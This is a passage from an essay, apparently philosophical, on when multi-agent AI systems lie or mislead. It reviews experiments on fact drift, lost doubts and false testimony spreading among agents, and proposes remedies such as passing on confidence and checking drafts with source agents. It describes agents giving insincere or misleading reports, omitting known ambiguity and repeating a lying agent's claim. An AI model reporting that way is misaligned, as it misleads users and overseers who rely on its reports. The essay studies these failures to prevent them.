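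This is the closest match to the loss of doubt in the first case, and it involves no deceiver. But the model that wrote such a note had been given the warning. The note was an insincere report if the model would have said no when asked neutrally whether anyone had verified the authorisation, and an error if the model had overlooked the warning. Hu didn't ask the models that question. The models were also small and available for anyone to download, so the rates may be lower for the best current models.

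A pipeline can distort facts as well as lose them. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, set up a pipeline that turns a technical report into an advertisement. An "engineer" interprets the report, a "designer" drafts the advertisement from that interpretation, and a "product manager" polishes the draft without seeing the report. They ran it three times on each of five product reports, and GPT-5 scored each advertisement from 1 (accurate) to 10 (invented) for how far it had drifted from its source. The averages for the five products ranged from 5.67 to 7.33. A score of 4 to 6 means that the advertisement omits important limits, for instance by calling a device "beach-ready" when it is waterproof only in pools. Of the 61 deviations, 32 were omissions, 24 were exaggerations, three were misrepresentations and two were fabrications.

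The product manager may well have been sincere, since it had only the draft to go on. The designer's sincerity is less clear, because advertisers exaggerate on purpose. The researchers compared only the final text with the report, so we can't tell from the scores which agent introduced each change. They also didn't test a single agent that wrote the advertisement directly from the report, so some of the drift may come from the task rather than the handoffs.

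Another of their experiments suggests that an agent's place in a pipeline affects what it reports. They gave GPT-4o ambiguous requests, such as a trip to Springfield, a name several towns share. On its own, the model always asked what the user meant. As the first agent in a travel or trading pipeline, it never asked, in four set-ups with three runs each. It picked one Springfield and passed that on. In two of the set-ups, the message that reached the later agents showed too little sign of the ambiguity for anyone to expect them to ask about it, so they were only mistaken. The first agent's sincerity is doubtful, since the same model recognises the ambiguity when it works alone, though one could reply that nobody had asked it whether the request was clear.

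Agents also lose facts over several rounds of discussion. For *The Deliberative Illusion*, researchers took 710 moral disputes from Reddit and 1,044 news topics, split each one into short factual statements, and had a model pick out the key facts, those that could change someone's judgment. They gave each agent some of the facts and a side to take. In some groups, every agent could read every message, while in others messages passed along a chain or a tree.

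After three rounds, the agents' messages had lost between 22% and 72% of the key facts. On the news topics, GPT-4.1 lost about 70%, Gemini 3 about 37% and Qwen 3.5 about 29%, and the layout of the group made little difference. Most of the loss came from the discussion. GPT-4.1 agents lost 68% of the key facts on the news topics when they could all read one another's messages, compared with 19% when they wrote three rounds without reading them.

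The agents tended to keep general statements and drop specific ones. By the end, the facts remaining across the whole group gave a misleading picture of 65% of the moral disputes and 58% of the news topics, according to GPT-5. Groups also reached the wrong verdict in 19% of the moral cases that a single model had judged correctly when given all the facts.

Only some of this bears on lying. The study counted the facts that agents wrote down, and an agent that stops mentioning a fact may still report it if asked. A final statement that omits the fact could then mislead people about something the system has on record, much as Nicotella's advertisements did, without asserting anything false. Where the group had come to believe its wrong verdict, the verdict was an error rather than a lie. It is also hard to say what the agents sincerely thought, because the researchers had told them which side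 to take.

Sincere agents can sometimes pool partial information to reach the right answer. *When Truth Is Distributed* (Yan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) tested groups of five agents on 120 puzzles about an object that moves several times. In one, a turnip goes from a pantry to a box, then to a bottle, and back to the pantry. Each agent sees only part of the story, but together the five have enough information to work out where the object ends up. The groups were made up of copies of GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-v4-pro or Grok-4.5. Before the agents shared anything, more than 75% of their votes were "unknown", and no group had a majority for the right place. When every agent was honest, at least three of the four agents whose votes counted gave the right answer in 72.5% of the 360 runs.

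These groups reached conclusions that no member could have reported at the start, as in Lackey's example of pooled data. They had an advantage over the pipeline, though, because the agents read one another's reports. Of the 99 honest runs that failed, most ended without consensus, and a minority settled on a wrong place. In those runs, the agents were sincere but failed to combine their evidence. An accurate writer would tell the user that the agents couldn't work it out. The failure becomes a false statement only if the next step in the system requires a definite answer.

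None of these experiments compares what a system tells its users with what it does about the same question, as a test of the monitoring agent case would have to. Researchers could plant a fault in some software, let a monitoring agent deal with it, and have users ask about the software before and after the rollback. They should also do runs without a fault. If users get the same answers in both sets of runs, the fault isn't influencing the answers. If the answers become vaguer or more reassuring when there is a fault, something in the system is responding to it, and the researchers can look for the agent responsible.

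### Passing on the doubts

The most direct remedy for the first case is for each researcher to report its confidence along with its claim. A program can then multiply the figures, and the writer can say that the update may have caused the failure but probably didn't. Some evidence suggests that such signals help. Shi and colleagues found that an uncertainty signal reduced overconfidence in later agents for every model they tested. *Towards Agents That Know When They Don't Know* (2025) reports that agents that considered uncertainty when searching and summarising biomedical data produced nearly twice as many useful claims as ordinary database agents. Those agents were also trained using uncertainty, so passing it along explains at most part of the gain.

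A single number leaves out the reason for the doubt. A researcher might be only 80% sure because a log is incomplete, in which case somebody should look for the rest of it, or because two logs disagree, in which case somebody should find out which is right. *LProp* (2026) makes a similar point, that later agents can't work out from a score which alternatives to consider if they have to revise the conclusion. Shi and colleagues propose passing on part of the model's internal state. This preserves more, but people can't read it, and it may not work between models from different developers. For most systems, it seems better to pass on the number with a sentence explaining what the researcher doubts and why.

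The doubt also has to stay next to the claim. When Hu replaced a weak summariser with a better one, the wording of the warning survived in 98% of cases instead of 59%. But the new summaries tended to state the claim as fact and mention only at the end that verification wasn't available. Hu recommends attaching the claim's status to it as separate data, so that the status doesn't depend on how a model rewrites the text. Hu hasn't tested a complete system that does this.

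If a system calculates that its answer is only 41% likely to be true, stating that answer flatly is insincere by Marsili's test. A company worried only about being accused of lying might therefore prefer not to calculate the figure. Lackey's point about what a group should have known is the right response to such a company, because it would be choosing ignorance to protect itself.

### Letting the writer look things up

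Another remedy is to let the writer consult the researchers' notes or the original evidence. Huang and colleagues accept that showing everything to every agent would reduce drift, but object that it would greatly increase the text the system has to process. Letting the writer look up only what it needs would add less text, but the writer has to notice when it needs something. The travel and trading agents never asked for clarification, although the same model did so when it worked alone. So it is safer for a program to make the writer open the source for every factual claim in its answer. In the second case, the program could also block any message that describes the software as healthy while a rollback is pending.

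The writer also needs to know where each claim began. Yan and colleagues ran a version of their experiment in which one agent gave false testimony and then left, so only honest agents took part in the discussion. About 31% of GPT-5.5 groups reached the right answer, compared with 78% when the departing agent said nothing about the object. The honest agents had accepted the false report and repeated it to one another. A writer that consulted three of them could easily have mistaken one false report for three independent ones. Yan and colleagues therefore advise developers to distinguish first-hand evidence from repetition.

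### Checking the answer with the researchers

The system could also show its draft answer to the agents whose work it rests on. In the second case, this would work immediately, because the monitoring agent would object to "all is well". In the first case, it could easily fail. If the system asks each researcher whether the answer fits its findings, all four will say yes, since each finding supports the conclusion. The researchers have to see one another's confidence levels and judge the whole conclusion. It would also help to ask each researcher what important information the draft leaves out, since a selection of true facts can mislead.

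A reviewer who hasn't seen the evidence is a poor substitute for the agents who know the facts. When Yan and colleagues added three observers with no evidence of their own to discussions that included a lying agent, the groups became 90% less likely to settle on the false answer, but they didn't find the right answer more often. The observers mostly made the groups less certain. This is useful when a wrong answer does more harm than no answer, as it would for a customer whose files are at risk. Huang and colleagues suggest that a person should compare the final text with the source before publication. For a short advertisement, this is a better check than either kind of agent review, but it is impractical for thousands of customer messages a day.

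The check also affects whether an answer counts as a lie. Suppose the monitoring agent reads "all is well" and objects that the version is corrupting files, but the system sends the message anyway. The system can't be excused for ignorance, as a spokeswoman who never saw the test results could be. If the monitoring agent's finding is what the system believes, the message is a lie by Marsili's definition, even with the added condition that a liar must know what it is asserting.
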